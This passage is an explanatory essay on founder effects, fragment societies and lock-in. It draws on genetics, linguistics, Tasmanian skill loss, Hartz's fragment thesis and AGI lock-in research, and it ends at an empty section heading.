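# Founder effects and fragment societies: could whoever settles a frontier first decide a civilization's future?

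## Founder effects, fragment societies and lock-in defined

A founder effect is a lasting difference between a new population and its source that arises because the founders were few or unrepresentative. Biologists first used the term for genes, but it also applies to values and institutions. A small group that starts a settlement brings only part of what its home society contained, and has a lasting influence on people who never met its members. Whether this local influence could set the pattern for a whole civilization depends on several distinct things going right for the founders.

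Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with about 220 inhabitants and no airstrip, shows the effect on a very small scale. When Britain withdrew its garrison in November 1817, Corporal William Glass and two civilian partners stayed behind and signed an agreement to share costs and property equally. One article held that "No member shall assume any superiority whatever". According to Peaceful Societies' *Whaling History Connects Distant Communities* (2017), which follows a 1971 book by the sociologist Peter Munch, the settlers soon dropped property sharing as unworkable and forgot the agreement, which surfaced in 1932 in the possession of Glass's granddaughter in Connecticut. The islanders nevertheless kept the habit of equality. Under the St Helena Government's *Island Council (Tristan da Cunha) Ordinance, 1985*, as it stood in December 2020, no owner may keep more cattle and sheep than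 the Island Council approves.

The case is only suggestive, because pasture is scarce on a volcanic island and any community there might ration grazing, whoever had founded it. However, the website article *Economy Of Tristan da Cunha* says the limits are meant to stop better-off families from building up excessive wealth. The founders' other ideal, the absence of government, has held up less well. Munch (1964), in *Culture and Superculture in a Displaced Community*, found that it had survived a wartime garrison and an influx of teachers, nurses and administrators. But today an Administrator presides over the Council and may act against its advice.

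Language is a plainer example. William Masters settled Palmerston Island in the Pacific with a small group that included three Polynesian women, and insisted that everyone speak English. According to The New World's *Masters of a remote outpost*, most of the 60-odd islanders descend from him and still speak a form of English influenced by a Polynesian language.

### Settler societies, persistence and path dependence

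Neither island is a settler society in the usual sense, meaning one built by migrants who came to stay and to govern themselves, usually by displacing the people already there. Australia is a settler society, but British India was not, because most of its officials and soldiers eventually went home. The political scientist Louis Hartz used the term "fragment society" for a settler society founded by only one part of Europe's range of classes and ideologies.

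Persistence means that a past event or institution still measurably affects the same place or people generations later. Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on which of several possible earlier events happened. Continuity alone does not prove either. For example, if any settlers would have grown wheat on a given plain, we can't infer anything about who came first from three centuries of wheat farming there.

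The standard accounts of path dependence come from economics. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites two. Arthur showed in 1994 that early chance events can lock a system into a course, and North argued in 1990 that high transaction costs (the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements) keep inefficient institutions in place.

A toy model known as Pólya's urn makes the idea exact. An urn holds one red ball and one white. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats. Each new ball stands for a newcomer who copies a resident at random. The share of red always settles in the long run, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The first newcomer moves the red share from a half to either a third or two-thirds. The hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Once the urn holds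 100 balls, 70 of them red, the final share has a more than 95% probability of lying between 60% and 80%, even though no rule excludes white balls at any stage.

### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by this kind of fall in uncertainty. The report examines what artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can) would make feasible. It calls a feature of the long-run future locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability.

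The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations, so a society could go through a lock-in event without anyone in it noticing. Human extinction would count as a lock-in event. So would many independent groups sending waves of colonists in different directions, with coordination among them becoming permanently infeasible. The second event would lock in division, which is nearly the opposite of one founder prevailing.

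Finnveden and colleagues worry most about what they call global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors could end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Finnveden and colleagues don't require lock-in to last forever, but they have in mind at least millions of years. They concede that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains willing to change its mind.

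The philosopher William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward and prefers "persistent path-dependence". He argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas in some of the most important cases rulers could change course at any time but never will. Defining lock-in as a state that very probably persists does not help much, because a loose version of that definition includes too much and a strict one excludes a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. The definition also misses turning points. If either the United States or China became the dominant world power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had won could still matter to the very long run.

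MacAskill calls an effect persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future. He considers the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, and concludes from it that lock-in is only a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the threat models for lock-in, grants that MacAskill's phrase may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is succinct.

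Older uses of the term were narrower. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a 2022 book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson took it to mean the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Under the newer definition, values may keep changing as long as the range of their possible end points has shrunk.

### Local and global lock-in

Lock-in is local when it holds within one society while others differ, and global when it binds every powerful actor. Riedel has also used "global" more strictly. *What Is Lock-In*, a survey of definitions, gives his version as a single AI decision-maker with stable values that rules all life originating on Earth. A founder effect, however strong, begins locally, in a society that must contend with outsiders.

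Rivals are the obvious threat to lock-in. Among the cases Finnveden and colleagues collect, defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors with native allies brought down the Aztec empire after about a century. The threat of force can be enough. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rivals can also undermine a system by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom they cite, argues that seeing richer and happier societies abroad made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system.

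People can also leave. The religious dissenters who founded Plymouth in 1620 had left an English church they could not reform, and any founders with open country or another colony nearby face the same risk from their own dissenters. A society in those conditions has to make concessions to keep its people from starting a new one nearby.

Outside influence does not always prevail. A volcanic eruption in 1961 forced the whole population of Tristan to move to England, where they could compare their way of life with a far richer one. Most families went back in 1963.

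MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if the government faced no competing states and had AI to help preserve it. MacAskill also describes how local lock-in, in which a single country uses AGI to entrench its own institutions, could last indefinitely if that country later became the dominant power or kept a stable share of world power. Keeping a share would be easier under defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. But a country that only kept its share would preserve its own institutions indefinitely without imposing them on others.

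### Four links between a settlement and a civilization

For a founding group to set the course of a civilization, four things have to happen:

1. The founders differ from the society they came from.
2. Later arrivals and daughter settlements copy them.
3. The pattern survives new conditions and outside influence.
4. The settlement outgrows or outlasts its rivals.

Tristan followed much of this sequence. Its founders wrote down an unusual commitment to equality. Newcomers, among them a shipwrecked Dutch fisherman and two Italian sailors, married or founded families there and joined the community as they found it. The pattern at least partly survived a garrison and an evacuation. The sequence stopped at growth, because the island founded no daughter settlements. When most of Glass's remaining family left in the 1850s, they joined relatives in New London, an established whaling port where they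 could not set the rules.

At the other extreme, MacAskill suggests that the men who wrote the US Constitution might turn out to have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked. They enshrined liberal values that have persisted, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years while the country grew in power. For the suggestion to prove true, the United States would still have to reach superintelligence first, and the order that followed would have to rest on AI-enforced institutions built on those values.

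The probabilities of the links multiply. Write D for the founders' difference, C for copying, S for survival and G for growth, and let the bar mean "given that". Then:

P(all four) = P(D) × P(C | D) × P(S | D, C) × P(G | D, C, S)

If each of the four links has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%. At 80% each it is about 41%, and at 20% each it is under 0.2%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. They show how quickly a chain of individually plausible steps becomes improbable.

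The links may also be correlated, which is why each probability has to be conditional on the earlier links holding. Good land or a rich sponsor could help with copying, survival and growth. If those three always succeeded or failed together, with a 50% chance of success, the whole chain would have a probability of 25%. Correlation can also reduce the founders' chances. Tristan does not let outsiders settle, which protects the islanders' way of life but keeps the population tiny. If such a rule cut the chance of growth to 10% and the other links stayed at 50%, the whole chain's probability would be just over 1%.

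Even if each settlement has a low chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can be high. Ten independent foundings with a 6% chance each give nearly an even chance of at least one success. Real foundings are not independent, since success requires outgrowing rivals, but reasoning backwards from a country that succeeded can still mislead because it leaves out the settlements that failed.

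### The people already there

People lived on the land that settlers took, though settlers often described it as empty. Pilgrim Hall Museum, in Plymouth, Massachusetts, describes a map that the French explorer Samuel de Champlain drew in 1605 when his ship ran aground in Plymouth Harbor. The map shows the houses, planting grounds and Wampanoag inhabitants of Patuxet, the village where the English founded their colony 15 years later.

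Between the two dates, from 1616 to 1619, an epidemic of a still undiagnosed disease killed at least 75% and perhaps 90% of the Wampanoag, according to Pilgrim Hall Museum's *The Great Dying*, and nearly all of Patuxet's roughly 2,000 people. When the colonists stepped ashore in December 1620, weeds had overrun the cornfields but the trees had not yet grown back, according to American Heritage's *God…would Destroy Them, And Give Their Country To Another People…* (2026). *Survival of the Pilgrims* (2020) judges that Pilgrim history would probably have gone very differently without an epidemic this lethal, brief and localised.

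The survivors remained in the region. The Wampanoag leader Ousamequin, under pressure to pay tribute to the neighbouring Narragansett, who had largely escaped the disease, chose to ally with the English. In 1675 and 1676, colonists and their Native allies defeated a coalition led by his son Metacom, and English settlement spread over much of the land the Wampanoag had still held. Disease, war and dispossession cleared land for the founders at Plymouth and across most of the settler world.

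The settler societies that grew fast did so on land that other people had cleared, planted and mapped, often with those people's help and then at their expense. Part of the founders' apparent success was therefore a transfer from someone else. As far as anyone knows, Mars has no inhabitants, so settling it would avoid the gravest moral objection to earlier settlement, the dispossession of native people. But settlers there would also have no cultivated land, local allies or breathable air, so growth rates from Massachusetts or New South Wales are a poor guide to how fast a first settlement could grow. Tristan had no native people when Glass and his partners signed their agreement, and its population has never reached 500.

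## How small founding groups change what is passed on

If a founding group is small enough, chance alone makes it unrepresentative of the society it left, even if its members hold no unusual beliefs. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the first full account of this effect in 1942, building on mathematics by Sewall Wright and others. Mayr wrote about genes, for which the theory is exact enough to check against data, but it fits habits, skills and institutions less well.

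### Sampling, drift and growth

A founding party is a sample of the population it leaves. Suppose a share p of that population carries some trait and N people leave at random. The probability that none of them carries it is (1 − p)^N. If 5% of the source population has the trait, the probability that a party of 20 lacks it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, compared with about 0.6% for a party of 100.

Sampling also makes a few rare traits much more common. A trait found in one person in a thousand has only a 2% chance of being present in a founding party of 20. If one founder has it, its frequency starts at one in 20, fifty times what it was in the source population. That population has thousands of rare traits, so a few will probably spread this way.

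Genetic drift then randomly changes how common a variant is, because some individuals happen to leave more descendants than others. Drift is strong while the population is small, since each generation is in effect another small sample of the last. In a 2009 *Physics Today* article, Oskar Hallatschek and David Nelson simulated populations of 10 and 100 in which half the members carried a neutral variant, one that neither helped nor harmed them. The variant's share fluctuated randomly until it died out or took over, typically after about as many generations as there were individuals. A neutral variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so drift favours no particular trait.

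Once a settlement grows to many thousands of people, drift almost stops, and the surviving variants spread with the population. Only mutation or new migrants can bring back lost variants.

Geneticists measure diversity by heterozygosity, H, the probability that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population differ. N people carry 2N copies of each gene. After a founding, two copies drawn from the next generation descend from the same founder copy with probability 1/(2N), in which case they match. Otherwise they differ as often as two copies from the source did. One founding therefore multiplies the original diversity, H0, by 1 − 1/(2N). A chain of k foundings, each by N people from the settlement before, leaves

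H = H0 × (1 − 1/(2N))^k

Such a chain is a serial bottleneck. The formula assumes that each settlement grows immediately. If a settlement stays small, each extra generation at size N applies the same factor again.

| Founders per settlement | Chance that the first party lacks a 5% trait | Diversity left after 1 founding | Diversity left after 10 foundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 60% |
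| 20 | 36% | 97.5% | 78% |
| 50 | 8% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.5% | 95% |

Even two founders would keep 75% of a population's overall genetic diversity, but rare traits are much easier to lose. If skills travelled in the same way, 20 settlers chosen at random would speak the home country's language but might include nobody who could make glass.

### Evidence from human genes

Ramachandran, Deshpande and colleagues (2005), in *Support from the relationship of genetic and geographic distance in human populations*, looked for a serial bottleneck in the settlement of the world. They used 783 genetic markers from 1,027 people in 53 populations and measured each population's distance from Addis Ababa along routes that avoided large bodies of water. Genetic diversity, measured as heterozygosity, fell almost linearly with distance, from about 0.77 at Addis Ababa to about 0.64 at 20,000 km,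 and distance accounted for 76% of the variation. They then tested 4,210 points on land as possible origins. Distance from each of the 936 points in Africa explained the pattern better than distance from any of the 3,274 elsewhere.

Ramachandran and colleagues simulated 100 foundings by 250 people each to see whether repeated founding could produce such a slope. The formula above gives (1 − 1/500)^100, or about 82% of the original diversity, close to the 83% left at 20,000 km on the observed line. However, they chose those numbers to fit the data, and they note that other pairs in the same ratio would fit equally well. Ten foundings by 25 people, for example, also leave 82%. The data therefore show the accumulated loss but not the size of any founding party.

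Later work supports the general picture. *Worldwide human relationships inferred from genome-wide patterns of variation* (2008) used 650,000 markers from 938 people and found a pattern consistent with serial founding from sub-Saharan Africa. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (2023) found the same kind of decline in genetic diversity in a much more recent expansion within the continent.

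But describing human history as a chain of foundings leaves out later migration. Shriner, Tekola-Ayele and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient Human Migration after Out-of-Africa*, examined 3,528 people from 163 samples and found four episodes of mixing that a purely branching family tree can't represent. One involved Cushitic ancestry, which is found in East Africa and is partly related to Arabian ancestry. The effect of the genetic diversity lost in those foundings is still visible after some 50,000 years, even though the founders' descendants kept moving and intermarrying.

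### Gene surfing

A frontier can keep producing founder effects long after the first settlers arrive. In 2004 Edmonds, Lillie and Cavalli-Sforza simulated mutations that arose at the edge of an expanding population. Those that survived either stayed rare and near where they arose, or "surfed", travelling with the edge and becoming common over a wide area. Klopfstein, Currat and Excoffier (2006), in *The fate of mutations surfing on the wave of a range expansion*, found in further simulations that a new mutation's chance of survival depended largely on how close to the edge it arose. A surfing mutation can end up most common well ahead of where it began.

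Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, produced a similar effect in a dish. They mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were identical apart from a fluorescent marker, and placed a droplet of about a million cells on a plate of nutrient jelly. Only the cells in the outermost 0.07 millimetres or so could pass their genes into new territory, so drift could matter even in a population that would normally be far too large for it. Over four days the centre remained a speckled mixture while the new growth separated into single-coloured sectors. Cells taken from the sectors grew no faster than their ancestors. In another colony, one colour made up only 5% of the starting cells, but two spots of it still grew into sectors that reached the outer edge.

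The experiment suggests that the size of a settlement matters less than the number of individuals who start the next one. A country of millions could still have a small frontier population, and whatever that population happened to carry would spread into the new land.

The bacterial experiment also suggests when a single lineage will take over. A sector dies out when its two boundaries meet. On a straight front of limited width, the boundaries wander and sectors keep disappearing until only one colour remains. On a round colony, the growing perimeter eventually carries the boundaries apart faster than their wandering brings them together, so the remaining sectors survive. If settlers behaved like these bacteria, a corridor would tend to end up with one group, while a frontier open on all sides would stay divided among several early groups. But the bacteria could not swim, and Hallatschek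 and colleagues expect the pattern to last only where later movement doesn't blur it.

According to *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* (2020), theory predicts that even mildly harmful mutations can spread by chance at the front of an expanding population and build up during the expansion, and experiments with *E. coli* have confirmed this. A trait's spread across a settled region is therefore weak evidence that it helped anyone settle there.

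People on a settlement frontier can leave more descendants because of a real advantage as well as luck. Scientific American's *Why Pioneers Breed Like Rabbits* reported on a genealogical study of the Charlevoix and Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region, northeast of Quebec City, published in *Science* in 2011. The records covered more than a million people between 1686 and 1960. Most of the present population of Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean descends from people who lived on or near the moving edge of settlement. Women at the edge had about 20% more children who went on to have families, a measure called effective fertility, than women in the older settled core. Higher effective fertility ran in families at the edge but not in the core. If a family line kept a 20% advantage for five generations, it would become about two and a half times as large as a line that started at the same size without it.

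A comparison within Quebec separates the effect of isolation from that of growth. *Deciphering the genetic structure of the Quebec founder population using genealogies* (2023) found that the Saguenay population and the Acadians of the Gaspé peninsula both descend from a small number of founding families. The Acadians did not grow quickly, and language and cultural barriers meant they mostly married within their community. Both groups still had a strong founder effect and similar increases in average kinship, but Saguenay's founders left far more descendants because its population grew rapidly in the nineteenth century.

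### Speech sounds

In *Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model of Language Expansion*, Atkinson (2011) tried to extend the serial bottleneck to culture using phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words, such as the *t* and *d* in "to" and "do". He began with the observation that languages with fewer speakers tend to have fewer phonemes. If small founding groups lose sounds, then languages should have fewer phonemes the farther they are from where language began. He found this decline in a sample of 504 languages, with a best-fitting origin in central and southern Africa. After he allowed for the number of speakers, distance from the origin explained 19% of the variation, compared with 80 to 85% in studies of neutral genetic markers.

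Later analyses did not support Atkinson's result. Cysouw, Dediu and Moran (2012), in *Comment on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"*, pointed out that his coarse summaries gave too much weight to vowels and tones and too little to consonants. With fuller inventories and corrections for language family and number of speakers, the largest sets of sounds were in North America. When they applied Atkinson's method to the fuller data, they found one origin in eastern Africa and another in the Caucasus. When they applied it to other features of language, they found "origins" all over the world. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2012), in a comment with the same title, found that finer-grained data pointed to an origin in central Asia.

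The evidence for the proposed cause was weak too. Among languages with small populations, Cysouw and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of speakers and the number of phonemes (0.04). The link became significant only when they included languages with more than 100,000 speakers, and communities that large did not exist until long after people had settled most of the world. *Science* declined a letter from Goddard and Frohlich that made a simpler objection, but Language Log printed it in *Goddard and Frohlich Respond to Atkinson*. They argued that children have always learned to talk from a small number of speakers. A colony of 50 can teach a child the whole sound system of its language, even though it can't carry all the genes of its homeland.

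In *Rejection of a serial founder effects model of genetic and linguistic coevolution*, Hunley, Bowern and Healy (2012) tested the serial founder model on genes from 100 populations and phonemes from 725 languages. The genetic data met every prediction of the model. For instance, the San of southern Africa differed genetically from all the other populations, near or far, by roughly the same amount, as expected if they split off early. The phoneme data contradicted most of the predictions. Language Log's *Phonemic SFE disconfirmed* quotes the researchers' explanation that phonemes change so fast that any loss from a founder effect would soon disappear, and that neighbouring languages borrow sounds from one another.

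Newer studies have not restored support for the claim. According to Stanford News' *Human dispersal and the evolution of languages show strong link*, a 2015 analysis of 2,082 languages found that languages closer together tend to have more similar sounds, but both borrowing and common descent would produce that. Fort and Pérez-Losada (2016), in *Can a linguistic serial founder effect originating in Africa*, reproduced the decline with distance by assuming that languages started with few phonemes and gained them faster where people lived more densely. Pérez-Losada and Fort (2018), in *A serial founder effect model of phonemic diversity based on phonemic loss*, reproduced it by assuming the opposite, that sparse populations lost phonemes as they spread. If both gains and losses can produce the decline, it is poor evidence on its own for a founder effect.

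### Skills in Tasmania

Skills may be more fragile than speech, because a small community can depend on a few experts. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that this explained an apparent loss of complex tools in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia. In Henrich's model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight, and a larger population has more chances of producing someone who beats the old best. The average skill z changes in each generation by

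Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β how widely copies vary, and N the number of learners. Skill declines once N falls below e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 620 people. If it is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,670. The model therefore predicts a critical size but can't say what it is without good measurements of copying.

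*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) describes an objection from Bentley and O'Brien that the strong effect of population size may come from assuming that learners strongly prefer to copy the most skilled people and that unusually many people have extreme skill. With the kind of skill distribution Henrich used, which has this many extreme performers, going from 100 to 10,000 people raises the expected best performance by about 3.6 standard deviations, compared with about 1.3 for an ordinary bell curve.

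The evidence from real societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites counterexamples, collected by Read, of small populations that kept highly complex technologies. Tasmania itself may not have lost complexity. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review which found that simple bone tools disappeared while the islanders made more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

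The same paper reports an experiment in which successive groups of people built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Among these groups, flight distance improved only for those who saw one predecessor's work, and they improved no more than people working alone. Participants who saw more may have had too much to remember. Making paper planes is very different from a tradition that takes years to learn, so the experiment hardly refutes Henrich, but it does show that having more people to learn from doesn't always improve results.

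### Where people differ from genes

Real founders are rarely a random sample. They choose to go or are chosen, and organisers who need a blacksmith can recruit one. If 5% of a country belonged to a dissenting church and its members were 20 times as likely as others to join a colony, they would make up just over half the settlers. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would reduce chance errors but not this bias. A cultural founder effect can therefore be strong even in a colony of thousands, where chance would barely alter the mix of genes.

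People also learn from those who are not their parents, and can change what they have learned. *Demographic estimates from the Palaeolithic–Mesolithic boundary in Scandinavia* cites Strimling and colleagues' point that people acquire genes only once but can drop cultural information and pick it up again within a lifetime. A single teacher can restore a missing craft to a whole town. People can also reinvent what their founders failed to bring, though some practices are hard to recover. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over years, so a colony that lost part of the method for preparing manioc might not notice that anything was wrong.

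Conformity can remove a minority's habits much faster than drift does. Suppose each newcomer asks three residents at random and copies the majority. If a share p of residents has a habit, the share among the newcomers will be 3p² − 2p³. Starting from 20%, the habit falls to 10% after one generation, 3% after two and 0.3% after three. In a population of 1,000, neutral drift would typically take on the order of a thousand generations to make the habit either disappear or become universal. Conformity also strengthens whichever habit most people start with, which helps founders absorb later migrants.

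Accurate copying, whether by strict teaching, writing or error-corrected digital files, can protect a minority practice from accidental loss, but it can't make anyone adopt it. Tristan's founding agreement, for example, survived on paper for more than a century after the islanders had forgotten it.

Finally, ideas can travel without any settlers moving. If a tenth of a colony's people in each generation take a habit from the home country instead of from their neighbours, the average difference between colony and home shrinks by a tenth each generation, leaving about 35% of it after ten generations. If only 2% do so, about 82% is left. Colonies can also influence the home country, since people who never left can read a colony's books or copy its laws.

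## Hartz's fragment thesis and its critics

Founders' ideas can last for centuries, even if they are passed on imperfectly, as long as nobody nearby argues for anything else. Louis Hartz, who taught government at Harvard, built a theory of settler societies on this possibility. In *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955), he argued that Americans shared one liberal outlook beneath their political quarrels. By "liberal" he meant a belief in individual rights, private property and government by consent, and he used the philosopher John Locke as its symbol. *The Founding of New Societies* (1964), which Hartz wrote with several other scholars, extended the theory to Latin America, South Africa, Canada and Australia.

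### How a fragment forms

Hartz thought European ideologies grew out of conflict with one another. The feudal order, in which people inherited their ranks and owed duties to those above and below them, provoked liberals to attack privilege. Moderate liberals, whom he called Whigs, developed arguments that more democratic liberals, or Jacobins, then used against them. The Jacobins inspired the socialists and later came to fear them.

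Emigration cuts this sequence short. The Puritans who settled New England escaped persecution by Archbishop William Laud, but they also left behind the struggles over church, crown and class that produced Europe's later movements. As Hartz put it, "Marx fades because of the fading of Laud." Because a fragment society starts with only part of Europe's political range, it also misses some of Europe's later political development.

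Hartz expected such a society to change. With no aristocrats on one side and no socialists on the other, the settlers' outlook could develop further than it ever had in Europe. His examples were the democratic movement around Andrew Jackson in the 1830s and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal a century later. The theory therefore predicts that laws and policies can change, but only within a narrow range, which is close to what Finnveden and colleagues mean by lock-in.

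The last step turns an ideology into a national identity. The first settlers still thought of themselves as English or French, but their children had never seen the old country and took the ideas around them for the character of a new nation. Puritan and liberal beliefs became "the American Way of Life", and British working-class radicalism became Australian "mateship". Disagreement could then look like disloyalty. Hartz was writing soon after Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists and, according to Meynell's *Restoration, Not Renovation* (2006), wanted to explain how people could become so intolerant while defending freedom.

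### Why socialism needed a feudal past

Hartz's best-known claim was that socialism failed in the United States because feudalism had never existed there. Feudal society taught Europeans to see themselves as members of classes, so industrial workers could later see themselves as a class. It also left the memory of a community whose members had duties to one another, which socialists hoped to recover on equal terms. Overthrowing feudalism also gave Europe a revolutionary tradition. Americans had been "born equal", a phrase Hartz took from Alexis de Tocqueville, and poor Americans were more likely to hope to become owners than to want ownership abolished.

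Meynell explains that Hartz also thought cheap land and later industrial wealth sustained the belief that anyone could rise. A labourer with a fair chance of buying a farm might lose interest in socialism whether or not his ancestors had served a lord. We can't separate the effect of abundant land from that of having no feudal past by studying the United States alone, because it had both, which is a good reason to compare several settler societies.

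### The five cases

Hartz wrote on the United States himself, while Kenneth McRae wrote on Canada, Richard Morse on Latin America, Leonard Thompson on South Africa and Richard Rosecrance on Australia. Canada counts twice in the table because its French and English settlers brought different ideologies from Europe.

| Society | What the settlers brought | What Hartz thought they left behind |
|---|---|---|
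| French Canada | Feudal and Catholic order | Liberalism and socialism |
| Latin America | Feudal order from Spain and Portugal | Most of the Enlightenment and what followed |
| United States | Puritan and liberal individualism | Toryism and socialism |
| English Canada | Liberalism with some toryism | Most of socialism |
| Dutch South Africa | Calvinist and liberal outlook | Socialism |
| Australia | Working-class radicalism | Doctrinaire, Marxist socialism |

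Australia is the most useful comparison with the United States. Both had vast territories and no feudal past, yet Australia's Labor Party formed a national government in 1904, while American socialists never came close. If abundance alone prevented workers' parties, Australia should not have had one so early. Hartz argued that British radicals had brought their politics with them. But much of Australia's land was dry, and large sheep farmers held a great deal of the rest, so workers there may have had less hope of owning a farm than Americans did.

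Latin America fits Hartz's theory less well. It had repeated revolutions, whereas French Canada had the quiet history he expected of a feudal fragment. Hartz gave three reasons for the difference: Spanish and Portuguese feudalism was already unruly, imperial discrimination pushed American-born Spaniards towards Enlightenment ideas, and absorbing native peoples at the bottom of society made its hierarchy harsher. Each reason is plausible, but together they make the theory harder to test, because its defenders can use outside conditions to explain away any fragment that doesn't fit.

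### When the outside world returns

Hartz thought the founders' ideas depended on isolation and so were not permanent. By the twentieth century, that isolation was ending. The revolutions in Russia and China and the Cold War confronted Americans with ideologies that had not fully developed when their ancestors left Europe.

Hartz expected the first response to be panic. He wrote that a defender of the old consensus "exhausts himself in a thousand Treason Trials", along with excommunications and congressional investigations, but the intruder keeps coming closer, like a Martian in a horror story. According to Boland's university lecture notes, *U.S. Political Thought* (1995), the 1955 book ends with a more hopeful possibility, that contact would bring Americans "a new level of consciousness" in which they understood both themselves and other peoples better.

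If distance from rivals protects a founding group's ideas, then growing into a world power exposes those ideas to competition. For the founders to set the course of a whole civilization, their society would have to become strong enough to remove or silence its rivals before rival ideas took hold at home, and Hartz's theory gives no reason to expect this.

### The tory touch in English Canada

English Canada had a socialist movement much stronger than the American one, though weaker than those in Europe. Hartz attributed this to a trace of toryism, by which he meant respect for inherited rank and a sense that society is one body. The political scientist Gad Horowitz developed the idea in a 1966 essay. He called tory ideas "corporate-organic-collectivist" and liberal ones individualist and "rationalist-egalitarian", and argued that a country with both could combine tory community with liberal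 equality and arrive at socialism. Preece, a Canadian political scientist who quoted these terms from Horowitz, attacked the idea as a myth in 1977.

Horowitz traced the tory element to three groups: early settlers, the Loyalists who left the United States after its revolution, and the many Britons who arrived in the first half of the nineteenth century. The timing of their arrival was essential because of what fragment theorists call "congealment", the point after which a society treats its founding outlook as its identity and expects newcomers to adopt it. On Horowitz's account, the American outlook had congealed so completely that immigrants had to give up socialism to become American, but English Canada's was mixed enough that British immigrants could keep their tory or socialist ideas without seeming un-Canadian.

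The argument was popular, and the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Red Tory* credits Horowitz with making "Red Tory" a familiar label in the mid-1960s, when he applied it to the philosopher George Grant. But David Bell and McRae, who was Hartz's own collaborator on Canada, argued that the Loyalists were ordinary middle-class liberals who happened to support the losing side. In a 1997 collection, Janet Ajzenstat and Peter Smith re-examined the nineteenth-century Canadian elite and found little that was feudal. Smith saw businessmen who used talk of order to protect their trade and privileges, opposed by reformers with republican ideals. Ajzenstat saw mostly liberals who wanted constitutional limits on popular politicians.

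Forbes (1987), in *Hartz-Horowitz at Twenty*, argued that three of the five things Horowitz explained by the tory touch merely described it in other words. That left the strength of Canadian socialism and the centrist character of the Liberal Party, which had to answer attacks from both the left and the right. The socialists also did not sound very feudal. In 1935 the League for Social Reconstruction, a group of Canadian socialist intellectuals, proposed to judge public enterprises by profit and loss and to allow top salaries of $10,000 alongside a minimum of $1,200.

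Political parties offer another explanation. Roosevelt's Democrats absorbed many Americans who might otherwise have built a socialist party, and Horowitz himself wrote that young men who became New Dealers in the United States became socialists in Canada. The geography also fits his account poorly. Canadian socialists first won a provincial government in 1944 in Saskatchewan, which is far from the main Loyalist settlements and was settled mostly in the decades around 1900. Nelson Wiseman traced the differences among the prairie provinces to different waves of settlers. He kept Hartz's focus on who came but dropped the idea of a single founding moment.

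Horowitz answered his critics in *Notes on "Conservatism, Liberalism and Socialism in Canada"* (1978). He said he had never claimed that toryism was the larger part of Canadian conservatism, which he thought was mainly liberal. Some later scholars kept his tory strand but dropped congealment, so in their accounts Canadian ideologies could keep changing through conflict, as European ones had.

Meynell offers a more specific defence. In the late nineteenth century, students of the British Idealists brought to Canada a philosophy that treated freedom as something people achieve through membership of a community. One of them, John Watson, helped shape the principles of the United Church and taught much of the country's elite. The United States also had prominent Idealists, but their ideas never became as mainstream. Meynell infers that Canada's tory inheritance had made Canadians more receptive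 to Idealism. The comparison is good because similar ideas reached both countries, but Canada's size could also explain the difference, since a few influential professors could shape a small country's elite more easily than a large one's.

Scholars still argue over Canada's origins. In *The Surface of Things*, McKinnell (2025) calls Grant's account of those origins "fundamentally flawed" because Grant neglected the regime, or form of government. On this view, political choices are more than an expression of the culture settlers brought with them and deserve attention in their own right.

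### Republicans at the American founding

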